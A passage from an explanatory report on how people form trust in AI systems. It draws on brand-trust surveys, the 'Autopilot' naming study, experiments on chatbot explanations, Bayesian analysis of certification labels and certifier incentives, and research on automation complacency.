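| Gemini | 18% | +7 | 11% | 62% |
| Copilot | 12% | +5 | 7% | 63% |
| Meta AI | 12% | −4 | 16% | 43% |

More than twice as many people trusted ChatGPT as trusted Copilot, but among people who expressed either trust or distrust, the share who trusted each was the same. Rounding could shift these percentages by a few points, but not enough to create a large gap. ChatGPT's fame seems to have led more people to form an opinion of it without making those opinions more favorable.

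As many people trusted Meta AI as Copilot, but more than twice as many distrusted it. Meta AI was also fairly well known, with 63% of Argentines having heard of it. Nielsen (2025), in *3 key findings from new report on generative AI use*, notes that net trust was negative for AI products that people associate with social media companies. People may be judging Meta AI by what they think of Facebook and Instagram. The survey can't confirm this because it didn't control for the quality of the answers, and Meta AI may have given worse ones.

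Where people encounter an AI product may affect their trust more than the company's name does. Nielsen reports that AI answers in search engines had higher net trust than any of the standalone products, and half of the people who had seen such answers trusted them. Google's search summaries run on a version of Gemini, which only 18% of people trusted, so some of the trust in the summaries may come from the familiar search page. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the 50% is a share of people who had seen AI answers in search, while the 18% is a share of everyone, including people who had never heard of Gemini. A fair test would show two random groups the same answer, one on a Google results page and the other in Gemini's own window.

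The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that in the six countries from the earlier survey, 51% of people used a standalone AI system every week, up from 34% in 2025. Across all nine, 75% of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. But only 21% said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, compared with 64% who said it was faster and easier. People may start using AI for convenience and come to trust it afterwards, or those who distrust the answers may stop using AI for factual questions.

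An AI answer can carry the brand of a news source it cites as well as that of the company that made the AI. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, a comment piece in the trade publication Press Gazette, Reeves (2026) argues that trust in AI answers depends on those news brands. News publishers have an interest in that conclusion. If it is right, a chatbot could gain trust by citing a respected newspaper even when its answer misstates the article.

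### What drivers read into "Autopilot"

Some of the clearest evidence about names comes from a 2019 IIHS survey of about 2,000 American drivers. Interviewers asked what they thought would be safe to do while using five driver-assistance systems, giving each system's name but not its maker or a description of what it did. All five were Level 2 systems, so the driver had to stay in charge. Almost half of drivers (48%) thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Tesla's "Autopilot", compared with 33% or less for each of the other four systems. About 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap while using Autopilot, roughly twice the share for the other systems.

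The survey didn't tell drivers how the systems worked, so the gap can't be explained by differences in quality they saw during it. But the survey doesn't isolate the effect of the word "Autopilot", because many drivers would have recognised it from the news, and some of the 48% may have been recalling videos of Teslas steering themselves. An invented system with the same name would have been a cleaner test.

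Whatever its source, the belief did not match how the systems were designed to be used. General Motors designed Super Cruise, another of the five systems, for hands-free driving on mapped freeways, while Autopilot required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Yet drivers were more willing to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot than with Super Cruise. This is ranking drift, and a driver who is wrong about when it is safe to let go could kill someone.

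In December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department gave Tesla time to change its marketing or face a suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. The ruling doesn't establish whether the names caused any crashes.

### How experience can raise trust or lower it

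The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts trust in news from chatbots at 44% among users and 17% among non-users. Chatbot use is also higher in countries where more people trust chatbots for news, and this link is considerably stronger than the one for social media. The institute thinks trust helps people decide whether to use chatbots at all. But the numbers could look the same if good experiences with chatbots led users to trust them, or if a third factor, such as a young population, made people both more trusting and more curious.

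Using the same AI system should raise some people's trust and lower other people's. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in every 1,000, and each user asks it 200 questions. About 82% of users will never get a dangerous answer and may reasonably think the chatbot is flawless. The other 18% will get at least one and may lose trust in it. If users recognise only one dangerous answer in five, about 96% will notice nothing wrong. Users can therefore learn about common, obvious faults from experience, but they will often miss rare or hidden ones, which include many of the faults that matter for safety.

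People also draw broad conclusions from narrow experience. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan on how people form beliefs about what these models can do. If a friend is fussy about other people's grammar, you can reasonably guess that she writes well. People make similar guesses about language models, but the models' abilities don't go together in the same way. People who see a chatbot write an excellent cover letter may therefore trust its tax advice without evidence that the advice is good.

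Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that trust would follow a curve as people learned more about AI. People who know nothing about a technology often fear it. A little knowledge can make them overconfident, because they have seen what the technology does well but don't yet know where it fails. People who know a lot should know when to check it. To test this, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. The adviser was described as either highly competent or less so.

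As predicted, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the AI's advice, people with a little background relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. The description of the adviser, the difficulty of the task and people's general trust in AI also mattered.

The experiment gives stronger evidence about the descriptions than about the curve, because Horowitz and Kahn could assign the descriptions of advisers but not people's experience of AI. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in age, education or confidence, any of which could affect how readily they take advice. The levelling-off is also an average, so it could combine experts who trust the AI too much with experts who trust it too little.

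In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about beginners. They compared countries as well as individuals, and found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. These people found AI magical, even though they rated it as less capable and less ethical than more knowledgeable people did. The pattern was strongest for tasks that seem to call for human qualities, such as giving emotional support, and it reversed for drier tasks such as analysing test results.

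The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge with familiarity and experience, so someone who uses chatbots every day without knowing how they work would count as having some background. Tully and colleagues considered only knowledge, and would put the same person near the bottom. Tully and colleagues also measured openness to using AI rather than trust. Spotting aircraft is closer to analysing test results than to comforting someone, so on Tully and colleagues' account, the least knowledgeable people should be less enthusiastic about using AI for it.

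The 2026 Reuters survey included a literacy test with 52 true-or-false statements about AI. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), fg-zettelkasten's research notes on the survey, reports that people with higher scores were aware of more AI products. But among people with similar awareness, those with higher scores used and trusted AI slightly less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations. Learning about AI can therefore both raise and lower trust, by introducing people to products they might trust and to reasons for doubting them.

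None of this shows that knowledge makes trust more accurate. People who know about AI's limits may be better at spotting bad answers, or just more suspicious of all answers. To find out, a researcher could give a random half of the participants a lesson on AI's limits, then ask everyone how much they trust a good system and a bad one. If the lesson makes trust more accurate, it should lower trust in the bad system more than in the good one.

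### Longer explanations, more confidence

The best evidence on presentation is from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited 301 Americans and showed each one 40 questions with a language model's answers. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants used the model's explanation to estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

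A language model also has its own confidence in an answer, an internal probability that users don't normally see. Steyvers and colleagues compared this confidence with participants' estimates in two ways. The calibration gap is how much further people's estimates are from the model's true accuracy than the model's own confidence is. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two distinguish right answers from wrong ones, an ability Lee and See would call resolution. The score for this ability is how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would score 50%.

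| Model | Model's own confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

Participants were only slightly better than chance. The models had useful information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but the ordinary explanations didn't convey it.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may explain this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that does better on everyday questions could reasonably have guessed too high. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the poor discrimination, since a set with many doubtful answers gives people many chances to notice the difference.

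In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed different participants the same answer to the same question with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. With no explanation, participants saw only a sentence of about nine words giving the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still if the explanation was long, whether the answer was right or wrong. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, which is not a reliable difference.

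The model's tone also had a strong effect. Participants were much more confident when the explanation began with "I am sure" than when it began with "I am not sure". A company could exploit this by making its chatbot sound sure of everything. It might also do so by accident, since developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this training may produce explanations that are more convincing than they should be.

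The same sensitivity to tone can also make trust more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. Participants knew better which answers to doubt, but they didn't answer more questions correctly themselves. They followed the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%. Knowing which answers to doubt is of limited use without another source of information. The experiment didn't let participants look answers up, but people often can in real life.

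A chatbot's stated confidence may not help people much, because *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' stated confidence averages 88% when their accuracy is 79%, and that their overconfidence grows as questions get harder. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by using internal probabilities. Explanations can do some good. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses evidence that people judge better when an explanation lets them see where the model's reasoning differs from their own, so the trouble may be with explanations that are merely fluent.

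The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are now obsolete, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. That should reduce overtrust overall, since people who expect a chatbot to be right will more often be correct, but it would not help them find the mistakes that remain. Readers habitually prefer longer answers, and there is no obvious reason why a better model would change that.

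### When a famous name is a good reason for trust

It can be sensible to trust a well-known company more than an unknown one, because the well-known company has more to lose. Akerlof argued in his paper on lemons that a brand name lets buyers retaliate, since customers who get a bad product can avoid everything else sold under that name. If the threat of losing customers makes a company careful, its fame is evidence of safety.

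The argument depends on people noticing failures and tracing them to the company. Suppose a company could save an amount *c* by cutting back on safety testing, and would lose an amount *L* in future business if the public blamed it for the harm that followed. Let *p* be the probability that people notice the harm, and *q* the probability that they trace it to the company if they do. Cutting back is then a bad bet only if

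*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the company would save $10 million by cutting back on testing and stands to lose $100 million. If *p* and *q* are both one half, the expected loss is $25 million, and a selfish company will keep testing. If both are one fifth, the expected loss is only $4 million, and cutting back is profitable, even though the company is just as famous.

Driverless taxis come close to meeting the conditions. A crash in the street is hard to miss, the company's name is on the car, and American rules require a report. Cruise's driverless service stopped the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A chatbot's bad advice about a rash is at the other extreme. The patient may recover anyway, or get worse and blame the illness. If the advice did harm, the only record may be a conversation that nobody else reads.

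Even when failures are easy to see, a company's good reputation can be weak evidence that its product is safe. The threat of losing business gives a company little reason to be careful if its customers have nowhere else to go, or if it expects to run out of money next year. The threat is also too weak to deter a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth, since the company can't lose more than that. The reputation may also come from a different product. Google earned its reputation with a search engine, which is not much evidence about how its chatbot treats a suicidal teenager.

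Fame also differs from a good reputation, as Meta AI's figures show. Among the six companies compared earlier, the share of Americans with any opinion of a company had almost no correlation with its safety score. That comparison was too small to settle the matter, but if fame reliably made AI companies careful, there ought to be a correlation here. Requiring chatbot companies to report serious incidents, as driverless car companies must report crashes, would raise both *p* and *q* and make a well-known name a better sign of safety.

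## Judging how far an endorsement should raise trust

Someone who can't judge an AI company by its name may look for an endorsement, which is a statement, approval or label from an institution that vouches for a system. How much a label should raise trust depends mostly on how often the institution gives it to unsafe systems. Labels rarely show that rate, and most experiments on AI labels omit it too.

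### What a pass is worth

Suppose 70 of every 100 systems on the market are safe, and a certifier that tests them all passes 95% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. On average, it certifies 66.5 safe systems and 27 unsafe ones, so the chance that a certified system is safe is 66.5 in 93.5, or 71%. The certificate should therefore raise a buyer's estimate that a system is safe only from 70% to 71%.

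A stricter certifier also passes 95% of the safe systems, but only 20% of the unsafe ones. It certifies 66.5 safe systems and 6 unsafe ones, which raises the chance that a certified system is safe to 92%. Both certifiers could truthfully advertise that they recognise 95% of safe systems, and their labels could look identical.

These calculations use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If a share *p* of systems is safe, and the certifier passes a share *s* of the safe systems and a share *u* of the unsafe ones, the probability that a certified system is safe is

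*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *u*).

The certificate's strength as evidence is the ratio *s*/*u*, which is 1.06 for the first certifier and 4.75 for the second. If the ratio were 1, the certificate would provide no evidence of safety, even if the certifier passed only one system in a hundred.

The same label can also deserve trust in one market and not in another. In the artificial market with hidden lemons, every good system had a high accuracy score, and so did a third of the lemons. When three of the ten systems were lemons, 88% of the high-scoring systems were good. When nine were lemons, the test was just as strict, but only 25% of the high-scoring systems were good.

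A second certificate adds to the first only if the second certifier finds out something new. If one strict certifier's approval raises the estimated chance that a system is safe from 70% to 92%, approval from another strict certifier whose mistakes are unrelated would raise it to 98%. If the second certifier only reads the first one's report, the estimate stays at 92%.

### What the auditors looked at

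Real auditors check particular criteria, whereas the example treats safety as a single property. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) studied reactions to an existing label, the Digital Trust Label of the nonprofit Swiss Digital Initiative. A company that wants the label asks outside auditors to check its product against 35 criteria: 12 on security, 8 on data protection, 9 on reliability and 6 on fair treatment of users. The label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time.

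The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about six imagined uses of AI. Three were high-stakes (medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval) and three were low-stakes (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison). The label raised people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it in both kinds of case, and it had more effect when the stakes were high.

That is a problem because accuracy matters most in high-stakes cases, and much of the audit is about other things. One security criterion requires the provider to encrypt data in transit, and one reliability criterion requires it to keep the service running. A diagnostic program could meet both and still miss one cancer in three. The interviewees seem to have sensed this, since the label eased their worries about privacy more than their worries about the AI's performance.

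Survey participants also judged AI both with and without the label, which probably drew their attention to it. A busy person downloading an app might not notice the label.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from three experiments. A simple label raised people's trust in AI systems and their intention to use them, and a label that listed principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect. Listing the principles may help people understand what the auditors checked. But it doesn't make the audit stricter, so it could raise trust without good reason, as longer explanations did in the experiments on chatbot answers.

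De Almeida and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do, although their paper's subtitle says that labels "increase adoption". The first experiment had 128 volunteers, recruited through social media and direct messages, with an average age of 28. Most of them lived in Germany. All three experiments used scenarios, so they can't show whether labels lead people to choose safer systems.

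### Who stands behind the label

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals for AI generally had no effect on participants' trust. However, participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal trusted the AI system more because of it.

Bayes' rule can explain this. If you know nothing about an issuer, you don't know how many unsafe systems it passes, so ignoring its seal is reasonable. If you trust the issuer, you presumably expect it to reject most of them. The question then becomes whether the issuer is strict, and people may be no better at judging that than whether the AI system is safe. They may trust an institution because it is old and famous, or because they trust most institutions.

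Participants were also confused about verification seals. They understood these the least of the seal types in the study, even though verification was what they most wanted for AI systems.

*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports conjoint experiments with 203 Germans. In such experiments, people judge options that differ in several features at once, and researchers work out how much each feature counts. The choice of certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy people thought an AI application was. How often the certifier repeated its checks and which criteria it used had a moderate effect, and self-certification had almost none.

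People are right to discount a company's certificate for its own product. Giving the certifier's name more weight than the criteria and the frequency of the checks is more debatable, because the criteria and frequency directly affect how many unsafe systems get through, while the name is at best an indirect sign of that. Still, few people can evaluate technical criteria, and choosing an expert they trust may be the best they can do.

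Kahdan and colleagues also found that, for high-risk uses, people put more trust in certificates for the AI application itself than in certificates for how a company develops or manages its AI. This preference is sound, for the same reason that a company's overall grade in the AI Safety Index is a poor guide to whether its chatbot is safe.

### Systems without a label

Labels also affect trust in products that don't have them. In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, people who had seen a labelled AI system trusted an unlabelled one less. Whether they were right to depends on how many companies apply for the label.

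If makers of safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to apply to the strict certifier from the example, the unlabelled systems are a mixture of those that failed and those that nobody submitted.

| Share of systems submitted | Chance that an unlabelled system is safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 13% |

When a label is new and few companies have applied for it, its absence means almost nothing, and it would be unfair to trust companies much less for not having it. But if every company has to apply, a missing label is a serious warning.

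A label with several grades would give buyers more information than a simple pass. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness as low, intermediate or high. A higher grade raised people's trust, their intention to use the product and the amount they thought it was worth.

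Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with the intermediate grade. So if the label is voluntary, a company whose product gets the lowest grade does better by leaving the label off, and buyers will rate the product higher than it deserves. Requiring companies to display the grade would prevent this.

The two studies seem to disagree about unlabelled products, but the order of presentation may explain the difference. In an earlier study by Pfeuffer with a similar result, participants rated the unlabelled products before they saw any labels, so they had no labelled products to compare them with.

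Pfeuffer also found that the label on a product didn't change people's opinion of the brand. If real buyers react the same way, a company can sell a poorly graded product without damaging the reputation of its other products. That would weaken Akerlof's argument that a brand name lets customers retaliate. However, the brands were imaginary, and people may judge a company they know more harshly.

### When a certified system fails

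None of these studies gave people a working AI system, so participants could not discover that a label was wrong. A later experiment by Wischnewski, Alisa Scharmann, Annika Ridder and Nicole Krämer let participants use one. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, which summarises their paper for businesses, reports that 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. The system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable. The researchers measured trust and vigilance (how closely people intended to watch for mistakes) before and after participants used it.

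| Before use | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.53 | 3.19 |
| Vigilance | 3.67 | 3.87 |

The certificate raised trust and lowered vigilance before anyone had seen the system work. OwnYourAI reports the increase in trust as 10.65%, but that percentage depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. If they had numbered every answer one point lower, the averages would have been 2.53 and 2.19, an increase of 15.5%. The difference of 0.34 points is safer to quote.

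Reliable and unreliable systems both carried the certificate. If the researchers gave it to each kind equally often, the ratio *s*/*u* was 1, and the certificate contained no information about how well the system worked. Participants could not have known this. Their extra trust may have been reasonable given the certificates they had seen in ordinary life, but it was unwarranted in this experiment.

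After participants had used the system, its reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either. When the system was unreliable, however, the certificate indirectly lowered trust, because people had expected more of a certified system and were more disappointed by its mistakes. RC Trust (2026), Wischnewski and Krämer's research centre, says the certificates raised expectations beyond what certification can guarantee.

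This should worry companies that hope to sell a poor product with a certificate that is easy to get. It should also worry honest certifiers, because even a strict one will pass some bad systems, and customers who use one of those systems may stop trusting the certificate.

OwnYourAI reports that certification improved "relative AI reliance", especially for unreliable systems. This measures how often people whose own answer was wrong switched to the AI's answer when it was right. But someone who follows every piece of advice would get a perfect score. To show that a certificate helps people rely on AI appropriately, researchers also need to find that people with a certified system are at least as good at rejecting wrong advice as people with an uncertified one.

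### When experience corrects a label

Participants in this experiment soon learned that the label was misleading because the unreliable system made enough visible mistakes for them to notice within one session. Many dangerous faults are too rare or too hard to see for people to notice that quickly, so the experiment doesn't show that misleading labels generally do little harm.

Suppose a user believes the strict certifier issued a system's label, so she puts the chance that the system is safe at 92%. The system is actually unsafe. The table compares what she would typically learn from 20 uses if the fault causes frequent visible mistakes with what she would learn if it causes rare but serious harm.

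| | Frequent mistakes | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in a safe system | 1 in 20 uses | 1 in 100,000 uses |
| Rate in an unsafe system | 6 in 20 uses | 1 in 1,000 uses |
| What she sees in 20 uses | 6 mistakes | Nothing |
| Her belief that the system is safe, before use | 92% | 92% |
| Her belief that the system is safe, after use | 2% | 92% |

In the first case, her experience outweighs the label. In the second, her confidence rises by a fraction of a percentage point, because 20 uses without harm are slightly more likely with a safe system. She is wrong despite reasoning correctly, because only about 2% of users would see the harm within 20 uses.

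Faults that take a long time to appear have the same effect as rare ones. If a loan program unfairly rejects applicants, the bank may not find out for years, and it may never find out which of them would have repaid. Faults can also be frequent but hidden. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, the skin-lesion system's wrong predictions barely affected participants' trust, even though the researchers had told some of them about the model's limitations.

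Labels need to be most accurate where users are least able to check them. Carelessly certifying a translation app for tourists is fairly harmless, since a user who is served the wrong dish will notice that the app is unreliable. A careless certificate for a cancer-screening program could mislead people for years.

Pooling users' experience can reveal a difference in safety that individual users can't detect. If 10,000 people each use the unsafe system 20 times, it will cause about 200 serious harms, compared with 2 for a safe system. Anyone who collected the reports would see the difference, but each user has only her own 20 uses to go by.

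### Belief in safeguards

People may trust AI because they think someone is regulating it, even if they have never seen a label. Pfeuffer notes that people often assume, without good grounds, that AI in areas such as health care and hiring already has safeguards.

Gillespie and colleagues asked people about their trust in AI and how they expect governments and companies to govern it. Such a survey can test whether belief in safeguards predicts trust, but not whether it causes trust, since people who already trust AI may assume that somebody is checking it. The researchers had also surveyed 17 of the 47 countries in late 2022, but they questioned different people then, so comparing the two surveys can't show whether anyone came to trust AI more after learning about a new law.

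Even if belief in safeguards causes trust, the trust is warranted only if the belief depends on how strong the safeguards are. To test whether it does, researchers could describe strong inspections to some participants and weak ones to others, using the same official-sounding name for both.

### The case for independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues), published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, argues for certifying AI systems independently, based on what happens when people use them. It argues that companies that invest in safety can't prove it to customers or investors, and therefore can't charge more for it. It cites a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks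 as good.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that relying on companies to disclose their own faults doesn't solve the problem. A company that documents a weakness gives useful material to competitors and to people who want to sue it, and it can avoid both by keeping quiet. Internal safety teams are a poor substitute for outside checks because companies can close them. Meta, for example, disbanded its responsible AI team, and Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society division. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want an outside body to verify results and give buyers a signal they can understand, as certifiers do in health care and cybersecurity.

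The label experiments support part of this. Ordinary people can understand a label, and it often affects which systems they say they would use. The public also seems to want roughly what the paper proposes. According to OwnYourAI's summary of a study of experts and lay users, both groups thought certification should be mandatory for high-risk AI, with real-world testing and frequent checks. For medical AI, the experts wanted certifiers to assess doctors and software together instead of the software alone.

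But in the experiments, labels raised trust in imaginary products and in a system that didn't work. A careless certifier may therefore be able to offer companies much the same sales advantage as a careful one, at least until customers find out. Buyers who can't identify good AI systems would then have to work out which certificates to trust.

Basing certificates on real-world results would help, since a record of few injuries is harder to fake than a set of policies. It would also address the problem of labels that mostly cover data protection. But a new system has no record. By the 3/*n* rule, a certifier would need about 300,000 uses without a serious harm before it could be confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. AI companies may replace the model before then, and the certifier would have to decide how much of the old record still counted. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept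 that trustworthiness needs continuous evidence, but a label that customers see at launch would have to depend on tests.

They also want certifiers to verify that AI systems do good as well as avoid harm. This makes sense when deciding whether to use a system, because a medical program that saves many lives may be worth some risk. But it makes a single label harder to interpret as evidence of safety, since a very useful system with a moderate rate of harm might earn the same label as a less useful one that rarely hurts anyone. Separate grades for benefit and harm would avoid this confusion.

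### Who pays the certifier

If the companies that want certificates also pay for them, the certifier may have a reason to be lenient. Suppose it charges a fee only for the systems it passes. From every 100 applicants in the original example, the lenient certifier collects 93.5 fees on average and the strict one collects 72.5. To earn as much, the strict certifier has to charge 29% more per certificate, which companies will pay only if buyers value its label more.

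A certifier's concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep it strict. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* presents an economic model in which a reputation for accuracy attracts sellers of good products but sometimes drives away sellers of bad ones, who also pay fees. A stronger reputation for accuracy increases a monopoly certifier's profit up to a point but can reduce it after that, so the certifier may deliberately make its information worse.

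In the model, adding a second certifier improves discipline if each seller applies to only one, but competition can make the problem worse if sellers collect several certificates. The model undermines the assumption that an independent certifier will be accurate because its business depends on trust, since a certifier can be independent of the company that made the product and still depend on that company's money. It doesn't show that AI certifiers will behave badly, and a regulator could change their incentives by paying them from a common fund or punishing them for negligent passes.

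Somebody could measure directly how strict a certifier is by secretly submitting systems with known faults. If the certifier rejected all 15 systems submitted, the 3/*n* rule would put its pass rate for unsafe systems at no more than about 20%, the rate of the strict certifier in the example. The planted faults would have to resemble those in real products, because a certifier that catches a crude fault may still miss a subtle one. Printing the result beside the label would give buyers a rough value for *u*.

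## Checking whether misplaced trust changes behaviour

Trusting an AI system too much causes harm only if it leads a person to rely on the system more or check it less, the system makes a mistake, and the person doesn't catch it. Trust surveys cover only the beginning of this process, so to find out whether overtrust does harm, researchers have to watch what people do when the system is wrong.

### How well trust ratings predict behaviour

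People who say they rely on an AI system do follow its advice more often, but what they say is only a rough guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Squaring that figure shows that the ratings account for 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the recommendations. The ratings account for only 7% of the variation in how often participants used the AI's explanations. Participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to rate their reliance lower.

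Even a stronger correlation would not show whether trust leads people into mistakes, because following advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately, following its correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. For example, a user may trust a system highly because it usually agrees with her, and never find out whether she or the system is right.

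Behaviour is also hard to interpret without evidence about the system, as the adoption figures showed. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, adds that people who reject a useful system aren't always making a mistake, since some object to it on grounds of dignity or autonomy.

The most direct test would be to use something unrelated to quality, such as a famous name, to raise a random half of users' trust in the system, then plant the same errors for everyone and count how many each half let through. The experiment on certified and uncertified systems came close to this. It found that people intended to watch less closely for mistakes when a system was certified, but this result doesn't show whether they caught fewer errors.

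### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too poorly to notice its failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

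For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied. But when participants only had to monitor the system, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant.

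Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained this pattern by attention. Complacency occurs when a person's manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. A pilot who is busy steering watches the fuel gauge and the horizon and gives the automated display whatever attention is left, which may be very little if the display has been predictable so far.

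Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice, or to miss what it failed to flag, because people rely on its output instead of checking for themselves. A doctor who accepts a program's wrong diagnosis makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a tumour because the program didn't highlight it makes an error of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias also depends on attention, and overlaps with complacency. If they are right, changing how much people trust a system may not be enough to prevent either problem. A nurse who distrusts an alarm system can still miss its failures on a busy night, while a trusting colleague with only one patient may catch them.

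### How a safer system can lead to more harm

If users check an AI system's output less carefully after it improves, they can cancel out the improvement. Suppose a program that interprets blood tests makes errors in 5% of cases, and the laboratory staff who use it catch 90% of them. The developer then releases a version that makes errors in only 2% of cases. The staff see fewer mistakes, check less carefully, and catch only 30% of them. Uncaught errors rise from 0.5% of cases to 1.4%.

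| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an error | 5% | 2% |
| Share of errors that staff catch | 90% | 30% |
| Share of errors that staff miss | 10% | 70% |
| Cases with an uncaught error | 0.5% | 1.4% |

In 10,000 blood tests, the program makes 300 fewer errors, but the number of uncaught errors rises from 50 to 140. An auditor who tested only the program would correctly report that it had improved.

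To state the general condition, let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the old and new error rates, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ the shares of errors that users miss. The uncaught errors increase if

*m*₂ / *m*₁ > *e*₁ / *e*₂.

The new version is less safe if the share of errors missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In this example, the share missed grows sevenfold, from 10% to 70%, while the error rate shrinks by a factor of 2.5. The staff would have to catch at least 75% of the new version's errors to keep patients as safe as before. If the developer had got the error rate below 0.5%, however, the new version would be safer even if nobody checked it. Loss of vigilance is therefore most dangerous when a system is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still makes too many errors to be left unchecked.

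The condition assumes that errors are equally harmful under both versions and that people use the program equally often. If doctors ordered twice as many tests because the program was better, the number of uncaught errors would double again.

The catch rate can also fall when staff are as careful as before, because developers tend to fix obvious errors first and the ones that remain may be harder to spot. A researcher could distinguish this from complacency by planting identical errors in both versions. To decide whether to use a system, it may be enough to measure how well people and software perform together, as the Swedish mammography trial did, because that result includes the effect of any loss of vigilance during the trial.

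### When it makes sense to check less

It makes sense to check a system less often if it is wrong once in a million cases than if it is wrong once in ten, because people can use the time saved for work that needs more attention. On this view, some of what researchers call complacency is good judgement. To call it a failure, researchers would need to show that people check less than they should.

How many cases staff should check depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that each check in the laboratory costs $1 of staff time and has a 90% chance of finding an error if there is one. Staff who used to check every case now check a third of them, so they catch only 30% of errors. The table gives the total cost of checks and uncaught errors per 100 cases.

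| | If an uncaught error costs $30 | If an uncaught error costs $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, every case checked | $115 | $250 |
| New version, every case checked | $106 | $160 |
| New version, a third of cases checked | $75 | $453 |

The staff are right to check fewer cases if errors cost little, even though more errors get through. If errors are expensive, checking only a third of the cases costs nearly three times as much as checking them all, once the cost of missed errors is included. The staff may accurately estimate the program's error rate in both situations. Their trust would then be calibrated, and their mistake when errors are expensive would be misjudging what an error costs.

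People may also judge the harm from a mistake correctly but not suffer it themselves. A busy technician who skips a check saves her own time, but the patient suffers if the result is wrong. Her choice can be sensible for her and still put the patient at risk, so evidence that people use their attention efficiently isn't enough to show that they use it safely.

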